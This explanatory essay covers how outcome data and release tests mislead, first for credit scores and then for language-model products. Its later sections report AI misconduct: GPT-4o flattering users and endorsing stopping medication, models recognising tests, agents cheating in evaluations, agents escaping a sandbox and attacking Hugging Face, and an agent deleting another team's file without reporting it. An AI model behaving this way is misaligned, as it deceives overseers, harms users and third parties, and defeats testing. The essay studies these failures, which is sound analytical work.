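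Kozodoi and colleagues have two answers. In their simulations, the method beat testing on accepted applicants even when they badly corrupted the probabilities. The Monedo comparison also used real outcomes from loans made at random, regardless of score. The second answer is stronger, but it applies to only one lender. Another lender can't know how accurate its own probabilities are unless it makes some random loans too. Still, a rough guess about refused applicants is usually better than leaving them out, because leaving them out amounts to assuming that all applicants are as safe as those already accepted.

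### Guessing what refused applicants would have done

Lenders also train new scores on the same incomplete data. Reject inference is the practice of estimating outcomes for refused applicants so that the training data can include them.

The crudest version of reject inference treats every refused applicant as a defaulter. Parceling sorts refused applicants into bands by predicted risk, then randomly labels some in each band as defaulters, at a rate the lender thinks plausible. Lenders can also reweight the accepted applicants, but Mancisidor, Kampffmeyer and colleagues (2019) reported in *Deep Generative Models for Reject Inference in Credit Scoring* that earlier studies of this method found no significant improvement.

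The Heckman model is meant for outcomes that are missing not at random. It uses one equation for acceptance and another for default, and allows the unexplained parts of the two to be correlated. If people whom the lender accepted despite a poor record default less often than their record suggests, the lender probably knew something good about them that isn't in the data. The model uses that correlation to correct its predictions for everyone else. The correction depends on the assumed distribution of the unexplained parts, usually a normal one.

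Kozodoi and colleagues also propose their own method, bias-aware self-learning. It sets aside refused applicants who are very unlike accepted ones, since guesses about them are unreliable, and those who are very similar, since they add little. A simple model then labels only the remaining applicants whose outcomes it predicts with the most confidence, and a more powerful model trains on the enlarged data. The researchers used Monedo's random loans to test the scores trained in each way.

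| Training data or method | AUC | Share of bad loans |
|---|---|---|
| Accepted applicants only | 0.798 | 23.9% |
| All refused applicants treated as defaulters | 0.668 | 31.4% |
| Parceling | 0.804 | 24.0% |
| Heckman model, best version | 0.803 | 23.8% |
| Reweighting | 0.804 | 23.5% |
| Bias-aware self-learning | 0.817 | 22.1% |

The best method avoids only about 18 bad loans in every 1,000, and most of the others barely improve on ignoring refused applicants.

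The gains are small because reject inference adds no new facts about who repays. The labels come from a model trained on accepted applicants, and its mistakes go back into the training data. In the simulations, methods that labelled every refused applicant made the training data look like the full population, but so many labels were wrong that the scores hardly improved. Labelling only about 9% of refused applicants gave the best results on most measures. The Heckman model did best in the simulations when staff overruled the score in more than a fifth of cases. Monedo's approvals were fully automated, which may explain why the Heckman model gained so little there.

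Better evaluation appears to be worth more than better training. Assuming loans averaging $375 and a loss of half the money owed on each default, Kozodoi and colleagues estimate that their training method would add $2.97 of profit per loan. They estimate that Bayesian evaluation would add $29.27, because a lender that knows its real default rates can choose a better acceptance rate. Both figures are based on typical American loan terms rather than Monedo's, so the comparison is more informative than either figure alone.

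Later work has not settled whether reject inference is worthwhile. *Reject Inference* (2025) describes a field divided between people who attribute any benefit to chance and people who expect moderate gains. *Balancing Performance and Inclusion* (2026) presents a method that beat established ones on a measure designed for reject inference, but its developers found a trade-off between that measure and ordinary accuracy. A lender can't tell which measure to prefer without knowing how refused applicants would have repaid.

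Bücker gives a deeper reason for pessimism. Many methods that correct for hidden influences on a lender's decisions need a "shadow variable", a characteristic that helps predict default but had no direct effect on who got a loan. But a good credit score uses whatever helps predict default, so a lender that relies on one has already used every characteristic that could serve as a shadow variable. The exceptions are characteristics that are related to default in a way the score can't represent. For instance, if people with very short and very long loan histories both default more often, a score that can only add or subtract a fixed number of points for each year will miss the pattern.

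Bücker tested this on a German bank's records of 9,780 applications, of which the bank accepted 4,000. In an earlier analysis, Bücker and co-authors had used the number of months at the current address as the shadow variable, and estimated that a good borrower's odds of acceptance were about 939 times those of a bad borrower with the same record. That variable turned out to have almost no relationship with default. Bücker's recalculated 95% range for the estimate runs from 1.6 to about 630,000, and Bücker doesn't vouch for the reliability of the method behind even that range. None of the 13 recorded characteristics would have worked better. LendingClub's much larger 2014 dataset had no usable shadow variable either.

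### When a prediction changes the outcome

A prediction can change the outcomes themselves, as well as which outcomes a lender sees. Suppose a lender charges someone 30% interest instead of 10% because their score marks them as risky. On a three-year loan of $10,000, the monthly payment rises from about $323 to $425. A borrower who can spare $350 a month would have repaid the loan at 10% but defaults at 30%, and the lender records the default as a correct prediction.

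Payment size affects whether borrowers fall behind. Fuster and Willen (2017), in *Payment Size, Negative Equity, and Mortgage Default*, studied American mortgages whose interest rates fell sharply after the financial crisis under the terms of the original contracts. They estimated that halving a borrower's payment cut the risk of falling behind by more than half. This doesn't show how many defaults high prices cause in ordinary lending, but it means a lender can't treat a default on an expensive loan as proof that the borrower would have defaulted on a cheaper one.

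The clearest analysis of such predictions comes from medicine. In a hypothetical example from van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2023), in *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies*, a hospital gives radiotherapy to everyone with a certain late-stage cancer. To spare some patients the side effects, it starts treating only those whom a model expects to live longest, which means patients with slow-growing tumours. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital withdraws the treatment from exactly the people it helps. With illustrative figures and equal numbers of each type of patient, the results might be:

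| | Before the model | After the model |
|---|---|---|
| Six-month survival, slow-growing tumours | 70% | 70% |
| Six-month survival, fast-growing tumours | 50% | 30% |
| The model's AUC | 0.60 | 0.70 |

For every 100 patients with fast-growing tumours, 20 more die within six months, but the model's AUC rises. Anyone monitoring the AUC would conclude that the model had improved.

The opposite can happen when an alarm leads people to help. If a bank's model predicts that a customer will soon miss a payment and the bank extends the loan, the customer may never miss one. The prediction then counts as a false alarm, although it worked. A hospital's sepsis alarm can look worse for the same reason if doctors treat flagged patients in time. Van Amsterdam and colleagues raise this as a possible explanation for disappointing results such as those of the Epic sepsis model in Michigan, though it could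 apply there only if staff were acting on the scores.

Whether a change in AUC is good or bad therefore depends on who was treated before. A rising AUC is a bad sign if everyone used to receive a helpful treatment and the model takes it away from patients with poor prospects, but a falling AUC is a good sign if the model directs the treatment to high-risk patients when nobody received it before. These rules come from a simple setting with one yes-or-no characteristic and a previous policy that treated everyone alike.

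Calibration has a similar problem. A model is calibrated if, for example, half of the patients it gives a 50% chance of survival do survive. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that, in their setting, a model that is calibrated both before and after deployment has made no difference to anyone's chances. To find out whether a model helps, they recommend randomly giving some doctors access to it and comparing their patients' outcomes with those of other doctors' patients. A bank could similarly assign interest rates or early-warning calls at random.

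### Two failures of scores in use

An error at Equifax, one of the three big American credit bureaus, shows how a wrong score can go unnoticed by the people who rely on it. From March 17 to April 6, 2022, a coding error on an old server caused Equifax to miscalculate some of the facts that feed into credit scores, such as the age of a person's oldest account. Equifax then corrected the error, and the trade press reported it in May. In August, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that lenders had received wrong scores for millions of people. According to Equifax, fewer than 300,000 of them had a score that was off by 25 points or more.

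Lenders' repayment data would have been a poor way to find this fault. Lenders had no repayment data on the applicants they wrongly refused in those weeks, and those they wrongly approved might take a year to default. Recalculating a sample of scores from the original records would have exposed the error within days.

Another failure lasted for years before the 2008 financial crisis, as American lenders sold more and more of their riskier mortgages to investors. *The Failure of Models That Predict Failure* (Rajan, Seru and Vig, 2015) examined such loans from 1997 to 2006 and found that as these sales grew, lenders increasingly set interest rates using only the facts they reported to investors, such as credit scores, and ignored what else they knew about the borrower. A default model built on the early loans underestimated later defaults, especially among borrowers for whom that other knowledge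 mattered most.

This is expected when outcomes are missing not at random. In the early years, borrowers with weak records often got loans because a loan officer had found some other reason to think they would repay. The data therefore made weak records look safer than they were, and once lenders stopped looking for other reasons, borrowers with weak records defaulted more often than they had in the data.

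### Lending to some people at random

The most reliable remedy is to approve a few applicants whom the score would reject and see whether they repay. The cost depends mainly on the size of the loans. If 66% of the 1,967 loans Monedo approved at random went bad, instead of the usual 39%, the experiment added about 530 bad loans. Under the loan terms Kozodoi and colleagues assume, each bad loan costs the lender about $220, for a total of $117,000. They estimate that Bayesian evaluation earns a lender an extra $29 a loan. If knowing its true default rates earned the lender as much, it would recover the money after about 4,000 loans. Mortgages are hundreds of times larger, so a mortgage lender could afford far fewer random approvals.

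The sample can also be much smaller. An estimate of 66% from 1,967 loans has a standard error of about one percentage point. With 200 loans it would be a little over three points, still precise enough to show that ordinary applicants are much riskier than accepted ones. *The Illusion of Improvement* (Scarone and Baeza-Yates, 2026) found in experiments that approving 2% to 5% of refused applicants was enough to diagnose the feedback loop at almost no cost. The lender's usual figures would have discouraged these approvals, because accuracy was highest without them, even though they improved the quality of the lender's rejections.

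It is harder to judge whether random approvals are fair. They give a chance to reliable people whom the lender would otherwise refuse, and what the lender learns from them can help later applicants like them. But if the estimate for Monedo is right, more than three-quarters of the people it normally refused would have fallen behind on payments. Some of them would face fees, debt collectors and a worse credit record because of a loan that the lender expected to fail. Two applicants with the same record would also get different answers by chance.

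The law may not allow such loans either. American mortgage lenders must make a reasonable, good-faith judgement that a borrower can repay. The EU's 2023 directive on consumer credit calls for lending only when the lender's assessment indicates that the borrower is likely to repay.

A lender can reduce the harm by keeping the loans small, lending mostly to applicants just below the cutoff, and not reporting missed payments to the credit bureaus. Each of these choices also makes the results less informative. People who repay $200 might not repay $2,000, and applicants just below the cutoff reveal little about those far below it.

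Credit bureau records are a cheaper source of evidence, because some refused applicants borrow elsewhere and the records can show whether they repaid. However, another lender accepted these people, perhaps because it knew something good about them, and they may have paid a different interest rate. Their repayments can show that a lender's score leads it to refuse many reliable people, but they provide no evidence about applicants whom every lender refused.

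## Chatbots and other language-model products that passed their release tests

Lenders eventually learn whether the people they accepted repaid. Chatbot developers seldom learn whether a piece of advice worked, because nobody records the outcome. They do get many reactions from users, who can click a thumbs-up or thumbs-down button under an answer. In April 2025, OpenAI used such reactions both to train a new version of GPT-4o and to decide whether to release it.

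The update made ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, sycophantic, meaning it flattered people and agreed with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a model that validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) collects users' reports, including one that ChatGPT endorsed a person's decision to stop taking medication and another that it insisted, after an hour of conversation, that a person was a divine messenger. Nobody has published a count of such conversations.

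### How the update passed its review

OpenAI trains its updates partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, a set of reward signals scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. Staff test many small changes separately, combine the promising ones, and test the combined model before launch. The April update combined changes meant to make better use of users' feedback, what ChatGPT remembered about them, and more recent data. It went through four kinds of check.

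| Check | What it covered | Result for the April update |
|---|---|---|
| Offline evaluations | Maths, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness | Generally good |
| Spot checks by in-house experts | How the model felt to talk to | Some testers thought its behaviour "felt" slightly off |
| Safety evaluations | Mostly harm by malicious users, plus questions on topics such as suicide and health | OpenAI mentions no problem |
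| Small A/B test | Thumbs up or down, side-by-side preferences and usage | Users seemed to like it |

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, and the company's Model Spec, its published description of how its models should behave, explicitly discourages it. But no release test measured sycophancy, and the expert testers didn't name it as the problem, though some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI had to decide whether to hold back an update with good scores because a few people had a bad feeling about it. The company released the update, citing positive signals from users in the A/B test, and later described this as "the wrong call".

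The rollout finished on Friday, April 25. By Sunday OpenAI could see that the model was misbehaving, and late that night it changed the system prompt (the instructions that accompany every conversation) to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

The machine-learning researcher Nathan Lambert thinks many companies would have made the same choice. In *Sycophancy and the art of the model* (2025), he estimates that OpenAI had hundreds of measurements to look at, and notes that engineers learn to trust a measurement over a hunch. Odd behaviour is also common in new models and hard to pin down, so testers often have doubts about updates that turn out fine.

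Even so, the A/B result should not have outweighed the testers' doubts. Suppose one update in ten has a serious personality fault, and expert testers sense something wrong with 60% of the faulty updates and 15% of the sound ones. Their doubts then have a likelihood ratio of 4 and raise the probability of a serious fault from 10% to about 31%. A good A/B result would lower that probability only if faulty updates tended to do worse in the test than sound ones. People enjoy flattery, so a sycophantic update should do at least as well as a sound one, and a good result would leave the probability at 31% or raise it.

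By the same figures, about seven in ten of the updates that worry testers are sound, so a company that cancelled them all would lose a lot of good work. OpenAI could instead have delayed the launch and tested for the most likely faults. It already had researchers working on related problems, such as emotional reliance on the chatbot, and Georgetown Law lists two public sets of test questions for sycophancy.

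### Training and testing on the same approval

Among the changes in the April update was a new reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. A simplified version of the scoring shows how this can happen:

reward = (1 − w) × quality score + w × chance of a thumbs-up

Here w is the weight on approval. Suppose a user describes a bad business plan. A candid answer has a quality score of 0.9 and a 40% chance of a thumbs-up, while a flattering answer has a quality score of 0.5 and a 90% chance. When w is 0.25, the candid answer scores 0.78 overall and the flattering one 0.60, so training favours candour. When w is 0.5, they score 0.65 and 0.70, so training favours flattery. Training starts to favour flattery when w exceeds about 0.44. OpenAI has not published its actual weights,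 and real training uses many more signals.

By the same arithmetic, changes that look harmless alone can do harm together. If two changes each shift a quarter of the weight towards signals that reward agreement, the candid answer still scores higher when engineers test either change alone, but the flattering answer scores higher when they combine the two. OpenAI's early assessment was that something like this happened with changes that had each looked beneficial alone. Testing every combination is impractical, since ten changes can form 1,023 combinations, but a developer can test the final one for faults the changes might cause together.

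The A/B test then asked whether users liked the result. Training had already pushed the model towards answers that get a thumbs-up, so a good score was to be expected whether or not the answers had improved:

1. Training rewarded the model for answers that users approve of.
2. Users in the A/B test approved of its answers.
3. Therefore the model had become more helpful.

The conclusion follows only if approval is a good measure of helpfulness, and neither the training nor the test could check that. A larger test would have measured approval more precisely but would not have revealed the fault.

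Lambert quotes John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, who suggested that sycophancy probably arises when the person who writes a question also rates the answer. Having someone else rate the answer might help, but outside raters can be misled too. Georgetown Law cites a 2023 study by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, which found that models trained on human preferences often favoured a well-written sycophantic answer over an accurate one that contradicted the user.

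People can also misjudge how much a system has helped them. In a randomised trial, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) had 16 experienced programmers do 246 tasks on software projects they knew well, with AI tools allowed for some tasks and not others. The programmers took 19% longer with the tools, yet estimated afterwards that AI had made them 20% faster. The 19% is out of date because coding tools have improved so much since early 2025, but the misjudgement is still a reason to measure the work as well as ask people how it went.

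Some people Lambert knows in AI believed that OpenAI had made the model flattering on purpose and backed down only because of the backlash. Lambert thinks it was a mistake in training and testing, and reports that people who shape model behaviour at several companies are not trying to keep users hooked. Georgetown Law puts more weight on commercial incentives and on a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI had cut the time it spent on safety testing. OpenAI's account can't settle the motive, but the missing test would have mattered either way.

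OpenAI promised to treat behavioural faults, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, as reasons to block a launch even when A/B test results look good. It also promised to test for sycophancy before release, give spot checks more weight and run early trials of some updates with volunteers. According to Georgetown Law, by late July 2025 the company had not published technical details of its fixes, arranged for outsiders to verify them or disclosed the benchmarks it uses to decide on a release. Outsiders therefore had little way to tell whether the release requirements had become stricter.

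### Questions the tests leave out

OpenAI says people had started using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, a use it had seen much less of a year earlier and had not made a focus of its safety work. Test questions written for one kind of use can become unrepresentative as users find other uses, even if the model doesn't change.

ChatGPT's memory makes testing harder because the chatbot's answers can depend on facts stored from earlier conversations. OpenAI found that memory sometimes made the sycophancy worse. Lambert points out that a company testing for this would have to invent users with realistic histories, and could never cover them all. Staff at the leading labs are a poor substitute because many of them use carefully written prompts or special versions of the model.

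An average score can also hide a severe fault in a small share of conversations. Suppose 1% of conversations involve someone in a mental health crisis, and an update raises the rate of harmful answers in those conversations from 5% to 50%. The overall rate of harmful answers rises by only 0.45 percentage points, which a small A/B test could easily miss. ChatGPT had about 500 million weekly users at the time. If each had one conversation a week, the update would cause an extra 2.25 million harmful answers every week.

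The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), uses the term "evaluation gap" for the wider problem that pre-deployment test results don't reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be in practice. The report finds that benchmark scores often seem to overstate practical usefulness because benchmarks don't capture the full complexity of real tasks. For example, a programmer fixing a bug may first have to work out what a colleague's vague complaint means, whereas the problem in a benchmark question is usually already stated.

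*Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (Mondal and Bhardwaj, 2026) sorts 28 cases of this gap into three kinds. In the first, the measure is a poor proxy for what matters. For example, code can pass its tests but have security holes, as nearly 40% of the programs did in one study the paper cites. In the second, an early gain doesn't last, as when students finish more exercises with AI but don't remember more later. In the third, an average hides failures for particular groups.

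Mondal and Bhardwaj describe a hypothetical company deciding whether to give an AI coding assistant to 5,000 engineers. The vendor reports that the assistant solves 89% of benchmark problems and that engineers close tickets 32% faster. The company could approve the assistant based on those numbers without knowing whether junior engineers were learning less or security staff had more to fix. Mondal and Bhardwaj would have the company measure how each group's own abilities change over time.

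The 28 cases were chosen because benchmarks had misled, so they show how this happens but not how often. Several concern older prediction systems, including the Epic sepsis model and the COMPAS score used in American courts, although the paper's argument is about generative AI. Developers can make benchmarks less misleading by testing on prompts that resemble real conversations, but someone still has to decide which faults to look for.

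### Models that recognise a test

A language model can sometimes recognize that it is being tested, which is called evaluation awareness and may change how it behaves. Tests of a sepsis model work partly because that model can't distinguish a trial from a hospital ward. Bengio and colleagues report that it has become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, and that dangerous abilities could therefore go undetected before release.

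In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Needham, Edkins and colleagues measured whether models can tell tests from real use. They gave models 1,000 prompts and transcripts drawn from both and asked which were which. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a ranking accuracy (AUC) of 0.83, compared with 0.92 for people. The question itself may prompt a model to think about testing, so the experiment did not measure how often models consider whether they are being tested when nobody asks.

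Recognition matters when behaviour depends on it. Suppose a model takes a forbidden shortcut in 10% of real tasks but in only 1% of tasks that it recognises as tests, and that it recognises 90% of tests. The measured rate is then:

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 10% = 1.9%

The developer would underestimate the true rate more than fivefold. Running ten times as many tests of the same kind would only make the 1.9% estimate more precise. The error disappears if the model behaves the same way in testing and deployment, which it may well do even if it recognises a test. But a tester who sees good behaviour from a model that recognises the test can't tell whether it will behave the same way in deployment.

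A model can also spoil a test by exploiting gaps in it. The UK government's AI Security Institute counts it as cheating when a model leaves the permitted scope of a task or does something the rules prohibit. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, all five leading models the institute examined cheated unprompted in its cybersecurity tests in 2026. When asked afterwards whether they had cheated, the models called their conduct wrong less than half the time. The institute used another language model to search the records for cheating, and it treats its counts as minimums because that model may have missed some instances.

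The most serious known case came in July 2026, when OpenAI was running agents on ExploitGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, in a supposedly isolated environment. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board as they looked for ways to fool the automatic scorer. They got out of the environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. A score that includes answers obtained this way is weak evidence of the skill the benchmark was meant to measure. The attack also harmed a company that had no part in the test.

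GPT-4o's developers missed its sycophancy because they had no test for it. A company can add a missing test more easily than it can hide the signs of a test from a capable model.

### One name for a changing product

GPT-4o had served ChatGPT users well for almost a year by April 26, 2025, so they had reason to trust it. But their experience was with versions from before the latest update. OpenAI had expected that update to be subtle and didn't announce it in advance, so users had no warning that their experience might no longer apply. OpenAI admits that it also wrote too little about the changes in its release notes.

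A record of good service is evidence about a new version only to the extent that the new version behaves like the old one. This is a minor worry for a kettle, which doesn't change after purchase, but a company that runs a language model on its own servers can replace it overnight. After launching GPT-4o, OpenAI made at least five major updates to its personality and helpfulness under the same name.

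The service can change even when nobody changes the model. In August and early September 2025, users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. At first this looked like ordinary variation in performance, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025). Anthropic's incident notice *Model output quality* (2025) reports that the company found three bugs in the systems that deliver the model's answers. One sent requests to the wrong type of server, another put odd characters or broken code into answers, and a third made the system choose lower-quality wording more often than it should have.

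The first bug began on August 5 and initially affected 0.8% of requests to the Claude Sonnet 4 model, according to *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025). A routine change to how Anthropic divided work among its servers made the bug worse on August 29, and in the worst hour, on August 31, it affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. The share of users affected was larger because people send many requests, and about 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during this period had at least one message go to the wrong server.

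The bug would have been hard to detect with a benchmark in its early weeks. If the bug lowered the chance of a correct answer from 80% to 60% and affected 0.8% of requests, the average score would fall by 0.16 points. That is too small to distinguish from chance on 1,000 questions, where the standard error is about 1.3 points. With 16% of requests affected, the score would fall by 3.2 points, which might have been noticeable if somebody had run the benchmark in that hour. Anthropic's evaluations did not detect the problems users were describing, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake.

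Anthropic denied, in an excerpt reproduced by Willison, that it ever lowers quality because of demand, time of day or server load. Unlike the company, users could not check this against its logs, and for several weeks those who complained could not tell whether the product had changed or they had just been unlucky. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports that the company admitted the faults had gone unnoticed internally for too long.

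A business can partly protect itself by running a fixed set of its own tasks on the model every day. If the provider offers dated versions of the model, the business can also stay on one until it has tested the next. Staying on a dated version would have helped with an update such as OpenAI's, but not with Anthropic's bugs, which affected how the servers ran a model whose version had not changed.

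### Failures after release in 2026

In early January 2026, people on the social network X used Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to turn ordinary photographs of women and children into sexualised images. X first restricted image generation to paying subscribers, and later said it would stop Grok from editing photographs of real people to show them in revealing clothing. Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened a formal investigation on January 12.

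User approval would have been useless as a check on this fault, because the people who requested the images got what they wanted, and the people harmed were those in the photographs, who could not rate the output. To catch the fault before release, testers would have had to start by asking who else might be affected. The failure became public quickly because Grok posted many of the images openly on X, but the same fault in a private app could have gone on much longer.

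Failures of AI agents at work are harder to see. *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*, from Reward Hacking in the Wild, gathers 3,607 incidents that users described on public sites, such as programmers' forums. A language model labelled 622 of them as destructive actions, such as deleting files. Of all 3,607 incidents, it rated 121 as severe, meaning critical or irreversible harm, and more than three-quarters as minor or negligible.

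Nobody has verified these reports, and they come mostly from people who write about software online. Like the repository that Raji and colleagues used, the collection can't establish a failure rate, but it shows that people who gave real work to released agents describe many of the faults that safety researchers test for.

Customers can catch much of this themselves. *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, a collection by the evaluation organisation METR, includes 25 incidents in which an agent both overstepped its authority and deceived someone. In five, the agent took steps that could have fooled even a user who looked more closely. None of the agents effectively disabled a monitor or erased the evidence from its logs, so routine monitoring could have caught every case. However, some of these incidents happened during tests rather than in products, and logs help customers only if somebody reads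 them.

### How much released models differ

Models on the market differ enormously in how well they behave, according to results that the security company Gray Swan published in December 2026. Release is therefore not a reliable sign of good conduct. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* reports how often 20 models cheated as agents, averaged over 25 scenarios. Cheating includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose, and crossing a boundary the agent should have respected. In one scenario that Faisal describes, an agent had to free up space in a storage area shared by several teams. It deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using and finished without reporting what it had done.

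| Model | Developer | Share of runs in which it cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

All 20 models had passed whatever release tests their developers used, so a buyer can't use release to choose between them. Six scored 4.1% or lower, so a buyer who picked at random because all the models had been released would have had a 30% chance of getting one of those six.

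The developer's name helps more, since the seven models with the lowest cheating rates all came from OpenAI or Anthropic, but it is still a rough guide. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated almost eight times as often as its Gemini 4 Neon, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 cheated more than three times as often as Opus 5.5. A buyer who had read good things about "Gemini" or "Claude" would need to know which version the praise was about.

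Small differences in the ranking mean little. For Claude Opus 5.5, the margin of error runs from 1.2% to 7.8%, so the results don't show whether it cheats more than a model that scored 2% or 7%. The gap between 0.8% and 62.8% is too large for any plausible margin of error to explain. The results also leave out every candidate that a developer decided not to release, so they don't show whether release gates stopped even worse models.

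Gray Swan pays for these public tests itself and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. It keeps the test items secret so that they don't end up in training data and inflate the scores, but this also means outsiders can't judge whether each item was fair.

A low score for cheating also doesn't show whether a model has other faults. In Gray Swan's tests of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent reads, Google's newest Gemini models were among the strongest. The cheating score doesn't measure how useful a model is or how much damage its cheating would do. A model that rarely cheats but has access to a company's payments could be more dangerous than one that cheats more often but only formats documents.

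The percentages also don't carry over directly to other work. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* found that models with almost no cheating on standard tasks cheated more on harder versions, and suggests that training suppresses cheating only while the model can still find an honest solution. In the same experiments, simple changes that made the test environment harder to exploit removed about 88% of the cheating without reducing the number of tasks the models completed. A customer who takes similar precautions may therefore see less cheating than the tracker records, and one who gives agents very hard tasks in a loosely controlled environment may see more.

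The wording of a test can matter as much as the choice of model. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that it was being evaluated on its ability to play chess, and it used a chess program in all 20 runs. When Hoang added a definition of "your own ability" as what the model could work out by its own reasoning, Astra used the program in none of five runs. Five runs is a small sample, but the difference is large. Hoang argues that a model trained to use tools could reasonably have read the original instructions as allowing them, but this argument is weakened by the fact that Astra never disclosed in its final answers that it had used the program.

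Agents may also behave differently in teams. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually did so after seeing a teammate's cheat. When the shared record showed that a cheat had been accepted, 94% of the agents who saw it also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected a teammate's cheat, 34% still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that plans to run agents together would have to test them together, because their individual scores could make the group look far more honest than it is.

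## What a record of use can and cannot show

GPT-4o's April 2025 update passed its release tests, but within days users found sycophancy that the tests had missed. Episodes like this are the best argument for learning from use. Customers work in real conditions and far outnumber any team of testers, so they run into faults that nobody thought to test for. A long record of use can be stronger evidence than a benchmark, provided someone could notice the failures.

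### Releasing in order to learn

OpenAI calls its version of this argument iterative deployment. The company releases a system, studies how people use and misuse it, and applies the lessons to the next one. Its March 2025 post *How we think about safety and alignment* adds that this approach gives society time to adapt and lets people enjoy the benefits. The argument depends on AI improving in fairly small steps, so that lessons from one system still apply to its successor.

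An example from July 2026 supports the company's case. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model trained for long-running tasks. A limited group at OpenAI used the model and saw new kinds of failure that the pre-deployment tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, built new tests from the failures, began monitoring whole sequences of actions and then restored limited access.

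This kind of experience would still be needed even if testing improved. In *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild*, Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy (2026) point out that the data a system receives can change, that users adapt to its outputs, and that some people find uses the developer never intended. They also warn that competition rewards companies for releasing first and evaluating later, which harms society.

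Much of that harm falls on users. Volunteers in a drug trial know they are taking an experimental drug, and a safety board can stop the trial. ChatGPT's users in April 2025 had no warning that the model had changed, and the tests OpenAI wrote afterwards came too late for anyone who had stopped taking medication with its encouragement. People who don't use these systems are also at risk, such as the women whose photographs strangers gave to Grok.

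Miles Brundage, OpenAI's former head of policy research, objected that the 2025 post tips the company towards releasing a model unless there is incontrovertible evidence of immediate danger (Fortune, 2025). Under such a rule, a developer that tested less would find less evidence against its product and so have a stronger case for releasing it.

Delaying a release can also cause harm. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in several American cities, cites a RAND Corporation study that modelled the release of self-driving cars. It found that releasing cars only slightly safer than human drivers could prevent more harm than waiting years for much safer ones. This is a good argument for early release if the first cars really are slightly safer, but somebody has to establish that before there is any record of use.

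### How many uses are enough

Suppose a company says that its chatbot has given medical advice for a year without a serious failure. The claim is hard to assess without knowing how many times the chatbot gave advice and how anyone would have found out about a failure. It also matters whether next year's patients will ask similar questions, and whether the company changed the model during the year.

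If the answers are satisfactory, the number of uses puts a limit on the failure rate. Let p be the chance that a single use fails, and suppose the uses are independent of one another. The chance of n uses in a row without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The higher the failure rate, the less likely a clean record becomes. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with the record, set this chance to 5%:

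(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so:

p ≈ 3 / n

Under the rule of three, if n independent uses produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A thousand uses without a failure therefore rule out only failure rates above about 3 in 1,000. Showing that a system fails less than once in 100,000 uses takes 300,000 observed uses without a failure. If there is one failure, the limit rises to about 4.7/n, and the same claim could still be supported but would need about 474,000 uses.

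The calculation also helps estimate how many people a developer has to put at risk to find a fault. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has a 95% chance of appearing at least once in 30,000. A trial of that size would produce about three bad conversations. If ChatGPT's 500 million weekly users had one conversation each, the same fault would produce 50,000 bad conversations in a week. A small trial can therefore find fairly common faults with a tiny fraction of the harm, as long as somebody reads the conversations. For a fault that occurs once in ten million conversations, the trial would need 30 million, and wide release may be the only practical way to find it.

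The rule assumes that every failure gets noticed. If people notice only a share d of the failures, the limit becomes:

p ≈ 3 / (n × d)

If people notice only one failure in ten, 300,000 uses with no known failures support an upper limit on the failure rate of only 1 in 10,000. The detection rate, d, is zero when nobody can recognise a failure, and then no number of uses sets any limit.

Repetition also limits what a record of use can show. If 300 clerks each process the same kind of form 1,000 times, the log contains 300,000 uses but may cover little more than 300 different situations. Conventional software that handled a form correctly once will usually handle an identical one correctly again, so the repeats add almost no evidence that the software works.

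### When the failure rate must be extremely low

For some systems, no realistic amount of use could show that they are safe enough. Aviation authorities expect an aircraft system to fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. By the rule of three, showing this from use alone would take three billion hours without such a failure, or about 340 years for 1,000 aircraft flying day and night.

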